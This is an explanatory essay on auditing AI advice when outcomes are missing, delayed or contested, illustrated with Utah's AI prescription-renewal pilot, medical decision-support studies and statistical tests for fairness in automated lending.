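# Auditing AI advice when there is no outcome to check it against

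## What an auditor of AI advice needs to compare it with

AI advice is output from an AI system that recommends an action or answers a question for somebody who will act on it. Clinics get it about prescriptions, banks about borrowers, and law firms about the strength of a claim. A person may read the advice and then decide, or software may carry it out automatically. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria.

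People commission audits to learn how often the advice is wrong and whether it is biased, either systematically disfavouring one group or leaning towards one side. They also want to know whether a hospital or a council may rely on it, which an error rate alone cannot show. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay. An employer who rejects an applicant because they take a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence is drawing a conclusion that the system's accuracy cannot support.

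An auditor would ideally compare AI advice with ground truth, a fact fixed independently of the raters that settles whether the advice was right. Ground truth usually comes from an outcome, meaning what happened after somebody followed or ignored the advice, such as repayment, an adverse drug event or a court ruling. But an outcome can be a poor stand-in for what people care about. Lenders, for example, want to know about creditworthiness, which nobody can observe, so they use records of loan default instead. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) find this kind of substitution throughout automated decision support.

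Machine-learning researchers use "ground truth" more loosely, for whatever labels a dataset treats as correct. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every such set of labels through choices that could have been made differently. One example is a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its compiler put species of unknown edibility in with the poisonous ones and did not record which they were. If a model labels one of those species edible, it is marked wrong, even though nobody can tell whether it is. The argument applies to loans too, since somebody had to choose how late a payment must be to count as a default. But the auditor's ideal still holds, because an audit needs a fact that the people scoring the advice do not decide, such as whether $200 arrived in March.

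### Four pieces of advice

In January 2026 the state of Utah and the health technology company Doctronic agreed on a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to routine, guideline-based renewals. A letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) quotes the terms, which allow renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. A renewal is right if the patient still needs the drug and comes to no avoidable harm from it. A bad interaction may show within days, but slow organ damage may show only after years. The state will track refill times, adherence, satisfaction, safety and cost, according to Government Technology. Of these, safety bears most directly on whether the renewal was right, while patients may be satisfied with a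 drug they should have stopped taking months ago.

In the next example, somebody asks a bank for a three-year personal loan of $10,000, and an AI system recommends approval. From the bank's side, the advice was right if the borrower repays the loan, and the bank will know within three years. If the system recommends refusal and the bank follows that advice, nobody will ever know whether the applicant would have repaid.

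The third example is a legal memo. A company wants to hire an engineer whose old contract forbids work for a competitor, and asks an AI system whether a court would enforce that clause. The system writes a memo that cites cases and concludes that a court probably would not. A lawyer can check in an afternoon that the cases exist, but would need a court ruling to check the conclusion, and that may take years or never come if the parties settle.

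Finally, a city council asks for a policy brief on capping rent increases, and the brief recommends a cap with an exemption for new buildings. That advice is right if the cap does what the council wanted and its benefits outweigh its harms. Its effects on construction could take a decade to appear, and people may still disagree then about what the council should have wanted.

### How ground truth goes missing

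Sometimes outcomes exist for only some cases. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can see whether that person would have turned up in court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes this example from work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017 to explain selective labels, which are outcomes seen only for cases that received one decision. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that Begg and Greenes analysed the same problem in medicine in 1983, under the name verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, so a diagnostic tool's accuracy is measured on a skewed group. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further instances in hiring, child welfare, credit and wildlife conservation.

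Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of the 600 default. The default rate among approved borrowers is 5 per cent, but the rate among all 1,000 applicants could be anything from 3 per cent, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 43 per cent, if none would have. More records on approved borrowers will not narrow that range by themselves.

The problem is harder when the judgement that the AI system supports also determines whether the outcome is observed. After a cardiac arrest, doctors who expect a comatose patient never to recover may withdraw life support, and once the patient dies, no one can tell whether they were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore separates such cases into certain and uncertain ones. Ordinary scoring works for the certain cases, but advice on the uncertain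 ones can only be compared with an expert's guess at what would have happened.

Other outcomes arrive late, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard warning against scoring advice by an early sign instead. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death, and several drugs suppressed them. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers patients whose arrhythmia had already responded to one of the drugs, so an auditor who relied on the initial heart recording would have rated every prescription a success. The researchers then assigned these patients at random to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent).

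Even a prompt outcome may be weak evidence of the quality of advice if it has many causes. A borrower may default because a factory closed, and a company may lose in court although its legal memo was sound. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting rulings to context missing from the available documents, the judge's reading of the arguments, and shifting precedent and legislation. Bad luck also matters, so a single loss does not show that a memo was wrong to put the chance of winning at 70 per cent. With a hundred such memos, an auditor could compare the share of wins with that estimate, but policy briefs tend to come one at a time.

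In policy, the same numbers can also fit incompatible explanations. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded infections can mean more infection or better detection. More case counts of the same kind will not show which it is. The heart trial dealt with a similar problem by giving 725 people a placebo, but the council has only one city and therefore no comparison group.

Other questions are contested, meaning that competent experts with the same facts give different answers and can defend them. An answer is defensible if a competent expert could give and support it. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* gives the example of drafting a legal filing, where no single correct document exists because reasonable people disagree about which strategy to take. On such questions, there may be no hidden fact that would later show the auditor which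 answer was right.

A single piece of advice can have several of these defects, and the legal memo has all of them.

| Advice | Seen only for some cases | Delayed | Many causes | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewal | Nobody sees how a refused patient would have fared on the drug | Days to years, depending on the harm | Other drugs, other illness, missed doses | Seldom, for routine drugs |
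| Personal loan | Refused applicants have no loan to repay | Up to the last instalment | Job loss, illness, interest rates | Not on who repaid, but often on who deserved the chance |
| Legal memo | Settled disputes produce no ruling | Often years | The judge, the evidence, the other side's lawyers | Often |
| Policy brief | Only the adopted policy has effects to observe | Years or decades | The economy, migration, other laws | Nearly always, because aims differ |

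If an outcome is only delayed, an auditor can wait for it. An experiment can help separate causes that are hard to tell apart, and a bank can learn some of the outcomes it would otherwise miss by lending to a few people it would normally refuse. None of these methods helps with a contested question.

### Facts and values

Economists can disagree about the rent cap over facts or over values. If one expects it to cut new building by a tenth and another expects almost no effect, good enough evidence would settle the matter. But if both expect a cut of a tenth, no amount of rent data would settle whether security for existing tenants is worth the lost flats, or whether people who have not yet found a home should take priority.

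In advice, the second sort of disagreement is often hidden in a number. Suppose the brief ranks the council's options by a score that weights affordability at 60 per cent and housing supply at 40. Mukundan and colleagues observe that the choice of weights defines what such an index represents, so statistical fit cannot determine which weights are right. An auditor can check the forecasts that went into the score and whether readers can see the weights. But an auditor who marks the brief down for not using weights of 40 and 60 is grading it against a preference. Similarly, repayment data cannot determine how many defaults a bank should accept in order to reach more borrowers.

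### Agreement is not correctness

When there is no outcome to check AI advice against, an auditor can ask experts, but they may agree with the advice and still be wrong. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, notes that expert panels are often treated as the gold standard for producing labels. Suppose the legal memo gives the company 30 days to answer a claim, and two experienced lawyers both mark that sentence correct because they learned the rule before the legislature cut the period to 20 days. An auditor could find this mistake by looking up the deadline in the statute. If the lawyers had instead shared a mistaken view of how courts treat such contracts, there might have been nothing to look up.

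An auditor learns more from disagreement between raters than from agreement. If a question has one right answer and two raters give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. Raters who agree could both be wrong, by any amount.

AI graders, meaning language models that score another model's answers, show the same effect. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic classify why students had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree on everything. Kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models, but only 0.524 to 0.597 between the models and the human reference labels. The models weren't necessarily wrong wherever they differed from the humans, because the two human raters had disagreed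 on 29 of the 100 items before they settled on the reference labels, and Cohn and colleagues warn against treating either side as ground truth in such a case. Still, three models from rival companies shared a reading that trained people did not, so an auditor would be wrong to count them as three independent votes. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports something similar from a small medical sample, where all four AI graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

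Human experts can also come to share a view for reasons that have little to do with its truth. Doctors prescribed the heart drugs widely because they believed the drugs would reduce deaths. Following Bennett Holman's history of the episode, Leefmann (2021) argues in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* that cardiologists had been divided. The US drug regulator and the manufacturers organised a conference on what evidence the drugs would need for approval. The conference's leader, who had industry support, prevented critical discussion, and company marketing then spread the impression of a consensus. So when experts are unanimous, it is worth an auditor's time to find out how they came to agree. If they trained on the same textbook or heard the same sales talk, their agreement adds little to the opinion of one of them.

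### What the auditor may look at

Limited access to a model is a separate problem, and solving it does not give an auditor the missing ground truth. An auditor who has every parameter of a lending model still cannot know whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

In an output-only audit, the auditor can only query the system and read its answers. This is known as black-box access, and Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car. It still allows quite a lot of testing. For example, the auditor of the lending system can submit the same application twice with different postcodes and see whether the recommendation changes. A model's internals are its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the activations it computes while it answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "white-box" for full access to these,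 including the ability to train the model further, and "grey-box" for partial views, such as the probabilities behind each output. Development records are the training data, grading instructions, internal test results and other documents on how the developer made the system. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box".

More access of one type does not make up for lacking another. Cen and Alur explain that the same training data can produce many different models, so an auditor who has the data but cannot query the model does not know how it behaves. An auditor who can only query the model cannot directly see what the developer intended. Cen and Alur conclude that query access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, while Casper and colleagues argue that it is too little for a rigorous one, and both can be right. Outsiders mostly get only query access. *Frontier AI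 Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, most third-party assessments relied on public information and on products that anyone could use.

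## Prescribing: auditing against patient outcomes and doctors' reviews

Of the four kinds of advice, prescription renewals are the most likely to be checkable against outcomes. Hospitals record many drug harms, and medical researchers have long measured them. An auditor can use the researchers' method, which is to define the harm, set a follow-up period, build a comparison group and count how often the harm occurs in each group.

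If an AI system renews prescriptions for blood thinners, the auditor has to count both bleeds that put patients in hospital and strokes, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. If the auditor counted only bleeds, a system that refused every request would get a perfect score. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so the harm from refusals could be large.

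The auditor then sets the same follow-up period for every patient, say six months from the request. Setting it in advance prevents anyone from ending the count on a day when the figures happen to look good. A six-month follow-up will catch an early bleed but miss slow kidney damage.

Some people on blood thinners will bleed no matter who renews their prescriptions, so a count of bleeds means little without a comparison group. The best way to get one is to randomly assign half of the incoming requests to the AI system and half to doctors working as usual. If the system refers some of its patients to a doctor, they should still be counted in the AI group, because the audit is also testing the system's decisions about whom to refer. Whoever counts the bleeds and strokes should use the same hospital records for both groups and shouldn't know which group a patient was in.

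Auditing against patient outcomes takes a lot of patients. If serious harm follows 0.5 per cent of doctors' prescription renewals and 1 per cent of the AI system's, a trial needs roughly 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

### When sicker patients get different advice

It is tempting to skip the randomising and simply compare patients whose drugs the AI system renewed with patients whose drugs a doctor renewed. The trouble is that a cautious system sends the difficult cases to doctors. In this invented example, each side handles 1,000 patients:

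| Patients harmed | Renewed by the AI system | Renewed by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 18 of 900 (2%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| High-risk patients | 8 of 100 (8%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| All patients | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) |

The AI system does worse with both low-risk and high-risk patients, yet its overall figure is better because most of its patients are low-risk. Epidemiologists call this confounding by severity. An auditor who knows which patients were high-risk can compare patients at the same level of risk, as the first two rows do, but the records often lack that information. For example, a patient may mention black stools in the chat, and the system may rightly send them to a doctor, but a hospital database may have no field for that symptom. Random assignment helps because it spreads high-risk patients across both groups, including those whose risk nobody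 recorded.

The bias can also make the AI system look more dangerous than it is, if people without a regular doctor are sicker than average and more likely to use it. The Utah memorandum says that nobody can yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because of an unknown self-selection bias among users.

### How the Utah pilot works

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is a good test of how much a real audit can establish, because the state has published the contract and some results. To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. The system also checks a national prescription database. It then either recommends the renewal or escalates the request to a doctor.

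The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports instead that the company checks only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase.

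Sampling at the third-phase rate would often miss rare mistakes. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and one in 200 is dangerous. A 5 per cent sample has a 22 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous renewal, and a 10 per cent sample has a 39 per cent chance, but the reviewing doctor would still have to recognise the danger.

The contract's benchmarks are mostly about process. They include how often the system approves a request, how often doctors agree with it, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, and how satisfied customers are. The contract covers health outcomes through an annual review and a duty to report any adverse outcome that Doctronic becomes aware of. The duty to report is weak because a hospital that treats a bleeding patient has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The contract does not provide for a comparison group.

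It also doesn't set a pass mark. The state did set one for Legion, a company whose narrower pilot covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000.

### Reading the agreement figures

In May the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. In the other 9 per cent, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, which raised the share of renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97 per cent. Doctors thought the system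 was right to escalate 69 per cent of the cases it escalated and overly cautious in the other 31 per cent.

Neither news report gives the number of cases. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
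| AI escalated, doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated, doctor thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The published figures also imply that the second doctors overruled the first in about two thirds of the disputed cases. If q is the share of those cases that the second doctors approved, then 0.91 + 0.09q = 0.97, which gives q = 2/3. Because the published percentages are rounded, q could be anywhere from 59 to 74 per cent.

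When one Doctronic doctor asked for more information, another usually said there was no need. Fierce Healthcare attributes this to the expected disagreement between reviewers. That may well be right, but then we should expect a second doctor to disagree with some of the first doctors' approvals too, and nobody seems to have checked. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) promises further review where the doctor and the system disagree but mentions none where they agree. Under that procedure, a second opinion can raise the agreement figure but not lower it. A third doctor who approved two thirds of the remaining cases would bring the figure to 99 per cent without any change to the AI system.

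Suppose second doctors had also read the 655 approvals and reversed 5 per cent of them. That would be 33 renewals, more than the 22 that neither doctor approved. If the second doctor's view settled every case, the approval rate would be about 92.5 per cent (0.91 × 0.95 + 0.06), and it would fall to the original 91 per cent if second doctors reversed 6.6 per cent of approvals instead of 5. If a renewal needed both doctors' approval, the rate with 5 per cent reversed would be about 86.5 per cent. The 5 per cent is made up, but Doctronic could measure the real rate cheaply by giving a random sample of approved cases to a second doctor who doesn't know what the first decided.

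The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, claims that doctors agree with the AI system as often as they agree with each other. The same exercise would test that claim, but the published percentages cannot support it. They cover second opinions only on disputed cases, where the second doctor sided with the first about a third of the time. Disputed cases are harder than average, so that figure doesn't show how often the doctors agree in general.

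It also helps to compare the system with a program that approves every request without reading it. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the drug, first reviewers favoured renewal in about 74 per cent of all requests, so that program would have matched them about 74 per cent of the time. Doctronic's system matched them 85 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.61. It clearly distinguished between requests to some extent, but the 91 per cent figure overstates how well it did so.

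### What the reviewing doctors could see

Doctors judged the renewals on the information the AI system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new stomach ulcer, or the patient forgot to mention it, two doctors could both be wrong to approve a blood thinner. The Board's chair, Alan Smith, gave this example to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), adding that patients' circumstances have often changed when they come back after six months.

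According to the state's memorandum, the prescription database records which drugs a patient collected, while a full health record may also contain kidney function, blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a note that a specialist stopped the drug last month. The office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor by video, and ask those who decline for a reason. It argued that many ordinary renewals happen without the full record, since pharmacists and telehealth doctors often lack it and busy clinics approve refills with little individual review. This is a fair point about the care patients would otherwise get, but it is less reassuring about the audit, because a renewal can meet the usual standard and still harm the patient.

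The doctors also saw a recommendation, which may have made it easier to agree than to object, and they worked for Doctronic. This doesn't mean they approved renewals they thought unsafe, but an auditor would normally want reviewers whose employer has no stake in the answer. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. After any such change, the 91 per cent figure would apply to an older version. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford fears vendors will make significant changes to a system after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

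### No serious incidents

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This absence of reports is the closest thing to outcome data in the published results, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much evidence of safety it provides.

If each patient has a risk p of a serious incident, and patients are independent, the chance of seeing no incidents among n patients is (1 − p)^n. The largest risk reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. That value is roughly 3/n, which is why this is called the "rule of three". With 250 patients, the size of the first phase, the upper bound is 1.2 per cent. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would still have about an 8 per cent chance of getting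 through 250 patients without an incident.

The real number of patients could be higher or lower than 250. Counting renewals instead would be wrong, because Fierce Healthcare reports that many patients came back for second and third prescriptions, and several renewals for one person are not independent tests. If the system recommended renewal for 72 per cent of 250 patients, only 180 received the advice in question and the bound rises to 1.7 per cent. If, also, only half of serious incidents are reported to the state, the bound doubles to 3.3 per cent. With full reporting, no serious incidents among the 1,250 patients in the first two phases would lower the bound to 0.24 per cent. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients.

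Even a much larger number would not solve a problem with the first phase, in which a doctor approved every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. A clean record from that phase is evidence about the AI system and the doctor together. It is little evidence of how the system performs alone, which the state wants to know before it lets the doctor stop approving each renewal in advance.

### The Board's objection and the independent review

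On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued on medical grounds that every refill calls for a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

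The state refused the next day, saying that a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill. That answers the worry about the first phase but not the third phase, which was the point of the pilot. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. By then, the American College of Physicians (2026) had urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

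The state has since begun an independent evaluation, and its slides list third-party validation of the reported data among the improvements to the pilot. But seven months into the pilot, the published results still came from Doctronic's own doctors. In June, members of the Utah Medical Board discussed a working group or review panel, and one suggested involving local universities in the monitoring (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The programme kept growing in the meantime. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, with Intermountain and University of Utah Health also signing on.

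An independent evaluator who only repeated the doctors' reviews would remove the conflict of interest but not the other weaknesses. The evaluator would learn more by obtaining patients' full records, which would show what the system had failed to ask, and by checking hospital data for what happened to them afterwards.

### Finding a problem and fixing it

A yes-or-no verdict on a renewal also doesn't show whether the system understood the case. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand and colleagues (2025) looked at this more closely by running a language model over the health records of 277 patients in north-west England. An expert clinician reviewed each patient and graded the problems the model found and the changes it proposed.

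The model flagged every patient who had a medication problem, a sensitivity of 100 per cent. Its specificity was 83.1 per cent, so it correctly cleared about five in six of the patients who had no problem. But it got every issue and intervention right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9 per cent). An auditor would need both the sensitivity and this last figure to see that the model is good at detecting that a patient has a problem but often gets the specific issues or interventions wrong. The researchers traced most failures to poor reasoning about the patient's circumstances and fewer to gaps in knowledge about drugs. For example, the model would apply a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient.

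The researchers chose patients to cover a wide range of complexity and risk, so the percentages would differ in an ordinary clinic. They scored the model against the clinician's judgement and did not follow patients to see whether those who received the model's preferred changes did better.

### Fewer errors and the same recovery

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, developed the tool with OpenAI's models. Staff of both organisations took part in the study, which covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some of the clinicians had the tool and others did not.

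Independent doctors then rated a sample of the visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

These results are compatible. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a real improvement in treatment may barely change the recovery rate. Alternatively, the errors the tool prevented may seldom have mattered, or the raters may have preferred notes written with an AI system's help. The ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, and a null result on recovery can do so only if the study was large enough to detect a plausible benefit. This is awkward for an auditor, because the tool improved ratings, which are judgements, but hardly changed recovery, which is what patients care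 about.

### How much rests on outcomes

In Utah, nearly all of the published evidence is clinicians' judgement. The agreement rates rest on doctors' opinions, as do the ratings of disagreements as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The only evidence about outcomes is that no incidents have been reported. In England the evidence was all judgement, and in Kenya it was judgement plus patients' reports.

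A state could make more use of outcomes. With random assignment and access to hospital records, it could measure how often AI renewals lead to common, early harms, though not for every drug. Doctronic's list had about 190 drugs, so the 1,250 patients in the first two phases would average fewer than seven per drug. For rare or slow harms, and for most individual drugs, an auditor will have to rely on clinicians.

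The doctors' judgement does draw on patient outcomes, though, from earlier trials. Doctronic's original list included flecainide, one of two drugs that increased deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Clinical experts reviewed the list before launch and recommended removing several other medicines, but flecainide stayed on. After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about drugs of this kind, the state proposed removing it in a memorandum, and by July The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported that a drug for irregular heartbeats was off the list. The trial's patients had all had heart attacks, so a routine refill would be dangerous for someone who started flecainide safely and later had a heart attack. If the patient never mentioned the heart attack, the pilot's agreement rate could not have revealed that danger.

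## Lending: auditing against repayment

Lenders have the kind of outcome data that Utah lacked, because their own accounts show when a borrower misses a payment, whereas a hospital that treats a bleeding patient may never tell Doctronic. To check whether a lending system estimates risk accurately, an auditor can take all the borrowers it rated at a 10 per cent risk of default and count how many defaulted. If about one in ten did, and the forecasts are equally accurate at other levels of risk, the system is well calibrated.

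It is harder to tell whether the system treats different groups of borrowers fairly. Auditors have tried comparing approval rates, risk-adjusted approval rates, default rates and profits. The later methods in this list fix some faults in the earlier ones.

### Approval rates

If a lender approves 48 per cent of female applicants and 60 per cent of male applicants, its "adverse impact ratio" is 48 divided by 60, or 0.8. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes such ratios as the most common way to assess the fairness of lending algorithms, largely because researchers and regulators rarely get the rest of the lender's data. But the ratio doesn't show whether the women were riskier borrowers than the men. A low ratio may reflect a real difference in risk, and a ratio of 1 may hide unfair treatment of a group whose applicants were safer.

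An auditor can look for prejudice by comparing applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit histories, usually with a regression. This comparison is unreliable when the lender knew something the auditor doesn't. For example, an auditor who hasn't seen an applicant's records of missed rent may mistake the lender's reaction to them for prejudice. Online lenders' models often use thousands of variables, so the auditor may lack many of them.

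An auditor who obtains every variable a model uses can still miss that the model misjudges one group's risk. A model that never receives an applicant's race must give the same answer to any two applicants who match on everything it does receive. A regression that includes all of the model's inputs will therefore show no effect of race, and so will a test with matched applicants who differ only in race. Both results are correct, but the model may, for example, treat a short credit history as a bad sign in everyone, although in one group it mostly means that people arrived in the country recently. Members of that group would then pay too much for their loans, and the regression would not reveal it.

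### Default rates

The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test, which looks at whether borrowers repay their loans. If a lender holds minority applicants to a higher standard, only exceptionally safe minority applicants will get loans, and they will default less often than other borrowers. An auditor who finds this pattern has evidence of a double standard without having to reconstruct what the lender knew about each applicant.

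Becker's test has a flaw known as infra-marginality, which Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) set out to repair in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10 per cent. In group A, half of the approved borrowers have a risk of 2 per cent and half have a risk of 8 per cent, so the group's default rate will be 5 per cent. In group B, half have a risk of 5 per cent and half have a risk of 9 per cent, so the default rate will be 7 per cent. The test would suggest that the lender was more lenient towards group B, even though the lender applied the same limit to both groups.

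The lender's limit determines the riskiest applicant it will accept, while the default rate is an average over everyone it accepted, most of whom may be well below the limit. Equal default rates therefore also don't show that the lender applies the same limit to both groups. If it cut the limit for group B to 6 per cent, it would lose the borrowers with a risk of 9 per cent, and group B's default rate would fall to 5 per cent. That would match group A's rate, even though an applicant with a risk of 8 per cent could get a loan only in group A.

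Even an auditor who knows both the approval rate and the default rate for each group may be unable to tell which group a lender treated worse. Simoiu and colleagues show this with invented figures for police searches, where a search corresponds to a loan and finding contraband corresponds to repayment. Police search 71 per cent of "red" drivers and 64 per cent of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39 per cent of the red searches and 44 per cent of the blue ones. Police could produce these figures by searching red drivers when they see at least a 30 per cent chance of contraband and blue drivers only at 35 per cent, which is harsher on red drivers. They could also produce the same figures by searching red drivers at 30 per cent and blue drivers at 25 per cent, which is harsher on blue drivers.

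### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu and colleagues address this problem with the threshold test, which estimates each group's risk threshold directly. Applied to a bank with many branches, the test would start from a simple model of lending. Each group's applicants at each branch have a spread of risks. The branch approves everyone below its threshold for that group, and those borrowers default at the rate their risks imply. A computer then searches for the thresholds and spreads of risk that best reproduce the approval and default rates in the bank's records.

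On its own this would not work, because there is too much to estimate. With 100 branches and four groups, the auditor observes 800 rates, namely an approval rate and a default rate for each group at each branch. But each group at each branch also has an unknown average risk, an unknown spread and an unknown threshold, which makes 1,200 unknowns. Simoiu and colleagues get round this by assuming that risk splits into a part that belongs to the group and a part that belongs to the place. For average risk, φ, the assumption is

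logit(φ for group r at branch d) = φ_r + φ_d,

where logit(φ) is the logarithm of the odds, φ/(1 − φ). They make a similar assumption about the spread. If one branch attracts riskier applicants, it attracts them from every group to the same degree on this scale. The number of unknowns then falls to 606.

Simoiu and colleagues ran their test on 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest police departments and found that infra-marginality could make the outcome test misleading in practice as well as in theory. They did not apply their test to loans in that paper, and a lender that uses one automated model for the whole country has no branches to compare in place of police departments. An auditor would have to divide the applicants some other way, perhaps by state, and hope that the assumption about risk still held.

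The test also cannot distinguish a stricter threshold from an overestimate of risk. If a lender used one limit for everybody but overestimated women's risk, the test would show a stricter threshold for women. That would fairly describe how the lender treated them, but it would not establish that anyone had decided to treat them that way.

### Profit

Many lenders charge riskier borrowers more, which gives the auditor another way round infra-marginality. Take a one-year loan on which the borrower either repays everything or repays nothing, and suppose that the lender wants an average return of 8 per cent. If p is the risk of default, the right interest rate r satisfies

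(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.08.

To earn an expected 8 per cent on each loan, a lender should charge 10.2 per cent to a borrower with a 2 per cent risk of default and 18.7 per cent to one with a 9 per cent risk. It should then earn about 8 per cent from any large group of borrowers, however risky its members are. If it mistakes a 9 per cent risk for 12 per cent, it will charge 22.7 per cent and expect to earn 11.7 per cent at the true risk. An auditor who finds that one group's loans are unusually profitable has reason to think the lender overcharged that group for its risk.

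Real loans have monthly payments and partial losses, so Coots and colleagues measure profit by the internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the repayments, discounted for the time they took to arrive, add up to the amount lent.

The method assumes that the lender wants the same return from everybody. Some lenders want a higher return on risky loans to make up for the uncertainty, so a riskier group should be more profitable for them even if they treat everyone alike. The auditor needs to know which groups are riskier before interpreting a gap in profitability.

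### An audit of 79,251 loans

Coots and colleagues applied the profit test to three-year personal loans from a large US online platform, whose software approves and prices loans automatically. The platform gave them repayment records for 79,251 loans from 2019 and all the variables it used to estimate risk. US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race or gender, except for mortgages, so the platform estimated both from borrowers' names.

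The table shows the average annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan to the borrower, next to what happened afterwards.

| Borrowers | Average APR | Default rate | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
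| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

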